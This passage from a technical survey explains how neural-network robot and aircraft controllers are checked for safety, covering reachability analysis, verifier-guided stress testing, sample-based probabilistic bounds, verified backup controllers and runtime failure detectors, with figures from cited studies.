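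Sampling and exact methods can also agree. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) uses random samples to find regions in which, with high confidence, at least 99.5% of inputs are safe. An exact counting method then checked all 252 regions found for one network and confirmed the result.

### Controllers that use cameras

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) compared simulation with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a controller that taxis an aircraft using camera images. Their program rendered the camera image at each of about a million grid states, ran the vision network on it and stored the steering command. It then calculated backward from the edge of the runway to find every grid state from which the aircraft would leave the runway.

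The whole process took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a rollout from every grid state, at six seconds each, would have taken 67.5 days. The paper mentions about 100,000 starting points, which would take seven days, but the estimate matches the million points in its grid. Most of the time went into rendering images, and the backward calculation needs only one image per state. A simulator could also avoid much of the rendering by reusing the stored steering commands.

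The calculation showed an unusually large unsafe region near one end of the runway. There, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered toward it. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

Random simulation took an average of 145 rollouts to find this failure once, or about 15 minutes at six seconds per rollout. The reachability calculation took 6.5 hours, but it also mapped the rest of the unsafe states. With that map, the researchers could compare day with night, and one side of the runway with the other.

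The second controller steered a wheeled robot through an office. With five state variables, the grid had about 24 million states, and the calculation took 6.5 days. Simulating a rollout from every state would have taken an estimated 11,000 days, based on ten rollouts. In one failure, the robot drove into a glass door, apparently because the floor on the other side was visible to its network.

Neither calculation is a proof, because each uses the controller's commands only at the grid points. On the runway, these points were 22 centimetres apart across the width and 1.5 metres apart along the length, and the network could misread an image taken between them. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) later used DeepReach instead of a grid. This allowed one calculation to cover morning, evening and night under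 clear and overcast skies, though it still wasn't a proof.

Lin and colleagues' sound calculation for their rover took about 30 minutes to bound the controller's commands and 20 seconds to find the value function. Random sampling missed many of the rover's unsafe states, but it drew the errors uniformly and did not use the results of earlier rollouts. An adversary that chose the errors step by step, like the one Shi and colleagues trained against the ANYmal, might have found many more unsafe states.

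## Can testing and proof be combined?

The aircraft and Turtlebot studies ran a search and a verifier separately and compared the results. Engineers can also combine the two methods, for example by using a verifier to solve one step of a search exactly, or to rule out cases so that the search has fewer to try.

### A verifier inside a stress test

Adaptive stress testing struggles with camera images, because the adversary must choose a change to every pixel at every step. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a verifier to reduce this choice to one number. The paper tests the method on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second and taking one picture per second. A network with 32 ReLU neurons read each picture as a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels and set the rudder. In 400 ordinary simulations that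 started up to 5 metres off-centre, the aircraft was always within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

The adversary could then change every pixel by up to a limit $\delta$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At each step it chose only the size of $\delta$ and whether to push the rudder command up or down. The verifier Marabou found which permitted change to the 128 pixels moved the command furthest. Marabou returns yes-or-no results, so the program ran ten queries at a time, such as whether any permitted change could raise the command by at least 0.1. It then tested values between the highest "yes" and the lowest "no" until the gap was small enough. A tree search like the one Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X combined the adversary's choices into sequences.

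A run counted as a failure if the aircraft went more than 10 metres from the centreline. With pixel changes of 0.04, pushing the command in the same direction at every step was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035 this no longer worked, but the search found a failure in which the aircraft turned one way and then swung sharply the other way. At 0.028 the search still found a failure, which took 26 steps, and at 0.027 it found none. The attack worked best in the gaps between the painted dashes of the centreline. When Julian and colleagues repeated it from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed the centreline in a gap reached the edge.

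They also replaced Marabou with random sampling. At each step, the program tried 5,000 random image changes and kept the one that moved the command furthest. This took about as long as running Marabou. With image changes limited to 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. Random changes to 128 pixels mostly cancel out, as the walking robot's stray torques did.

Marabou's answer is exact for a single image, to within a small tolerance, but the method guarantees nothing about a whole rollout. With two choices per step, 40 steps allow about a trillion sequences, and the tree search tries only some of them, so the aircraft may still be unsafe at 0.027. The search can also miss the most likely failure. With six disturbances to choose from at each step, it returned a 46-step failure far less likely than the 21-step failure it had found with two, though the shorter one was still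 available.

The likelihoods are doubtful because they depend only on the largest pixel change. A carefully arranged pattern therefore gets the same likelihood as random noise with the same largest change.

### Ruling out cases before the search

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses proof first and then search. Its controllers are ordinary programs, not neural networks. One of them sets a car's throttle with one of four formulas, depending on whether the engine is above 3,300 revolutions per minute and whether the car is above 80 miles per hour. Over ten control steps, the program could apply the formulas in $4^{10}$, or about a million, different sequences.

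RampoNN first calculates the range of commands each formula can give. It uses one neural network to model the engine and another, built directly from the specification, to calculate the margin. For each partial sequence of formulas, it bounds the margin over all possible continuations. If the lower bound is above zero, every continuation is safe, and RampoNN discards them all at once. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo then searches the remaining sequences.

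The program can discard almost nothing unless the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore used Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLUs. On a given interval, such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, so its value lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. They tested a neural network model of a water tank, with four layers of 1,024 neurons. With Bernstein polynomials, the computed set had 2.5 times the volume of the sampled set; with ReLUs, it had 220 times the volume. The ReLU version of RampoNN discarded so little that it reached the three-hour time limit.

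The full method cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. For the engine controller over ten steps, only the full method found the violations that needed long sequences, while S-TaLiRo alone ran out of time.

The researchers also used RampoNN to debug the engine program. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. They added a rule for high speeds, and in about a minute RampoNN found a new violation at the moment the program switched to that rule. It found no violations in the third version in 17 minutes.

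This result combines proof with search. The sequences that RampoNN discarded are safe as long as the engine model's error stays within the assumed bound. S-TaLiRo found no violations in the remaining sequences, but it can miss some. The paper also reports violations from its timing experiment in what appears to be the same third version, so the two experiments must have used different settings.

### A small verified controller around a large planner

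Many robots use a large model to plan a path and a separate controller, called a tracker, to follow it. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verify only the tracker. Their planners include diffusion models and a vision-language model, while the tracker has at most 100 neurons. At each step, the tracker receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the plan, and it returns a command that reduces them.

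The verifier treats a finished plan as a fixed list of numbers, so it does not need to analyse the network that produced it. It combines the tracker and the equations of motion for all steps into one calculation and uses CROWN's linear bounds to enclose the result. The bounds hold for every starting state in a stated box and every disturbance within a stated limit. The verifier certifies the plan if the computed sets of possible states avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal.

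The tracker for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had two layers of eight neurons. Proving that it could follow one plan past a spherical obstacle over 100 steps (five seconds) took 36 minutes. Larger trackers followed plans more accurately, but their computed sets were looser.

Nath and colleagues do this work before the robot operates. They draw many plans from the planner and keep the certified ones in a library. During operation, the planner proposes a new plan, but the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. The library must contain enough plans to preserve the variety of the planner's behaviour. If 5% of the planner's proposals resemble a particular safe manoeuvre, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one such plan.

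On a simpler quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the tracker alone raised the share of safe plans from 78.5% without feedback to 94.4%, out of 126 plans from a diffusion model. On a simulated wheeled robot with a vision-language model as the planner, only 16% of 50 plans were safe even with the tracker, while the certified library was safe from every state in the same starting set. The method discards every plan it can't certify, so the planner itself did not improve from 16% to 100%.

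The proof does not cover the planner. The planner may misread the image, choose the wrong object or misinterpret the instruction, and the closest plan in the library may not do what the user asked. If the planner produces no plan that passes, the robot has nothing to follow. The proof also depends on the positions of the obstacles. If they move, the program can check the stored sets against the new layout in about 0.12 seconds, but it still needs their new positions. Like any safety proof, this one assumes that the model matches the robot. It also checks for collisions only at discrete time steps.

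One experiment shows why it helps to run simulations alongside the proof. The simpler quadrotor followed a plan that passed close to an obstacle, and the computed over-approximation of the states it could reach overlapped that obstacle. Nath and colleagues treat such an overlap as immediate proof that a collision is possible, but an over-approximation can overlap an obstacle that the robot never reaches. Seven collisions in a million random simulations proved that the danger was real.

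### Guarantees from random samples

Random rollouts can support a guarantee even for a system that no verifier can handle, though the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The scenario approach uses the lowest margin in a set of rollouts to bound the margins of future ones. For example, if the walking robot completes $N$ independent rollouts and its lowest margin is 4 centimetres, the approach bounds how often future rollouts will have a smaller margin.

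Imagine the margin level that a share $\epsilon$ of all possible rollouts fall below. If at least one of the $N$ rollouts fell below that level, then the lowest observed margin is below it too, and at most a share $\epsilon$ of future rollouts can go lower still. The tester is therefore wrong only if all $N$ rollouts stayed above the level, which has a probability of $(1 - \epsilon)^N$. To keep this below an acceptable chance of error $\beta$, the tester needs

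$$(1 - \epsilon)^N \le \beta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1 - \epsilon)} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

| Share of future rollouts that may go lower ($\epsilon$) | Rollouts for a 5% chance of error | Rollouts for a one-in-a-million chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 13.8 million |

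The formula is the same as for the zero-failure bound, so covering rarer failures requires just as many rollouts here. Raising confidence requires relatively few more, because reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many rollouts. Unlike the zero-failure bound, the result also includes a margin. After 2,995 rollouts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most one future rollout in 1,000 will come closer than 4 centimetres to failure. The guarantee doesn't limit how badly that one rollout goes. Engineers can also use the scenario approach to choose several controller parameters from the same set of rollouts, but the set must then be larger.

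*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) reports such a bound for a four-legged robot that had to avoid four randomly placed obstacles for at least 15 seconds. The bound was at the 99% level, and separate validation data confirmed that it was conservative. For $\epsilon = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires only 299 rollouts, which is a practical number to run but far too few to test a one-in-a-million claim.

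Bounds on the worst rollouts can rank controllers differently from averages. Akella and colleagues describe a comparison of two neural networks that steered a simulated car through a left turn, with 1,000 rollouts each. The first stayed in its lane in 97.5% of rollouts and the second in 86.3%, but the second had the better average margin. The second followed the lane more closely once it had settled, and its worst deviations came early in the turn.

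Conformal prediction bases its guarantee on how scores rank. Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each rollout looks, and the tester has recorded the scores of $M$ successful rollouts for calibration. The method assumes that these rollouts and the next successful one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their $M + 1$ scores is equally likely. The new score then has a $1/(M+1)$ chance of being the highest. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest calibration score, the chance of a false alarm on the next successful rollout is at most 9.1% with ten calibration rollouts and at most 2% with 50.

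To limit the false-alarm rate to one in a million, the tester would need 999,999 calibration rollouts. This is a third of what the scenario approach requires, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a rate above the limit. The scenario bound holds with 95% confidence for the set actually drawn.

Either guarantee can fail when conditions change, because new rollouts then come from a different distribution. Feedback is another problem, because data from feedback-controlled systems often violate exchangeability, as Nath and colleagues point out. Each state in a rollout depends on the one before, so a robot that stumbles at step 200 will probably look unusual at step 201 as well, and the rollout's 500 steps can't be treated as 500 exchangeable samples. Testers can avoid this problem by giving each independent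 rollout a single score.

A harder problem arises when the robot acts on the monitor's output. If it slows down whenever the score rises, it may enter states it never visited during calibration, because the monitor didn't slow it down then. The calibration rollouts and the new ones then come from different closed loops. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as errors occur, but they guarantee only a long-run average error rate. For the walking robot, an average of 1% over 10,000 steps would allow 100 errors in a row, lasting two seconds.

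### Switching to a verified backup

Engineers can also protect the robot while it operates. A monitor watches a large, unverified controller and switches to a simpler, verified backup before the robot reaches an unsafe state. The proof then requires almost no information about the large controller, but it does have to cover the switch.

Suppose a large network steers the corridor robot and can move it up to 0.4 metres to either side per step. The original controller, which halves the robot's distance from the line, is the backup. The walls are 1.3 metres from the line, and people push the robot by up to 0.6 metres per step.

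The backup must be safe from every state in which it might take over. If the robot is right next to a wall, the backup's correction and the worst push leave it $0.65 + 0.6 = 1.25$ metres from the line. The backup therefore keeps the robot off the walls from any position between them.

The switch must also happen early enough. In one step, the network and a push can together move the robot a metre, so the monitor can leave the network in control only within 0.3 metres of the line. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the limit shrinks to 0.25 metres. If the switch takes effect one step late, the network and the pushes can move the robot 2 metres before the backup takes over. No position in the corridor is then safe, even though the backup is still correct.

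A safety filter is less restrictive because it checks each command before the robot executes it. With exact measurements and no delay, the filter can accept any correction that would put the robot within 0.7 metres of the line without a push. Even the worst push then leaves the robot within 1.3 metres of the line. If the network proposes any other correction, the filter substitutes the backup's, which always passes because it would put the robot within 0.65 metres without a push. Every step therefore ends where the backup can take over, so, as with a barrier function, a proof about one step covers rollouts of any length.

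Returning control to the network is safe here because the filter checks every step. Other robots need a separate argument. A walking robot may have one foot in the air and be tipping forward when its backup takes over, so the proof must include those states. Cutting motor power might be an adequate backup for a slow delivery robot, but it would make a walking robot fall. The proof also doesn't show that the robot completes its task, since the backup may be in control most of the time.

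Some safety filters are neural networks with no proof of safety. Nath and colleagues tested one on a simulated wheeled robot. The filter overrode commands it classified as unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 rollouts stayed safe. They attribute the failures to its training, which enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

In the corridor, the monitor only has to compare a distance with a limit. A robot that folds a rope using camera images has no such simple limit, so researchers train detectors to look for signs of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two signs. The first is an unfamiliar observation, which they detect by training a network on successful rollouts to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is larger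 when an observation is unfamiliar. The second is a wide scatter among the possible next movements that the detector draws from the robot's controller. This measure allows for a few distinct good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The detector raises an alarm when both the prediction error and the scatter stay high over a short period.

The detector needs no examples of failure. Römer and colleagues set its thresholds using 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. They then tested it on rollouts that included changes such as different block sizes and a twisted rope. The table shows the averages for three ways of setting the thresholds and for a version that raises an alarm when either score is high.

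| Alarm rule | Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms among successes | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Conformal, varying over time | 28% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Conformal, constant | 41% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores high | Varying over time, no guarantee | 9% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high | Varying over time, no guarantee | 0% | 95% | 2% |

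The conformal guarantee limits false alarms in successful rollouts under the calibration conditions. It doesn't limit missed failures, because doing so would require examples of failures. The researchers averaged results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but the measured rates were 13% and 16%. The changed conditions probably explain much of the difference. The researchers also used the same rollouts to train the detector and set its thresholds, although the guarantee strictly requires separate ones. With only ten calibration rollouts, exchangeability alone can't guarantee a rate below 9.1%.

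Performance also varied between tasks. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged was 96% for pushing a chair but only 66% for sorting blocks, where guessing would score 50%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents another detector that needs no failure data, which checks whether the movements a controller plans now agree with those it planned a moment earlier. Römer and colleagues found that this check averaged 68% over the five tasks, compared with 78% for their own method.

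An alarm helps only if there is still time to act. The experiments measured when the alarm came relative to the task's time limit, but they did not test whether a backup could still have prevented the failure. The detector also has no backup attached.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose a controller fails in one rollout out of 1,000, and the detector performs as in the first row of the table. For every failure it catches, it would interrupt about 220 rollouts that would have succeeded. Even if a perfect backup took over after each alarm, the failure probability would fall only to about one in 3,600. Reducing it to one in a million would require a detector that misses at most one failure in 1,000, and showing this with 95% confidence would mean testing the detector on about 3,000 failures without a miss.
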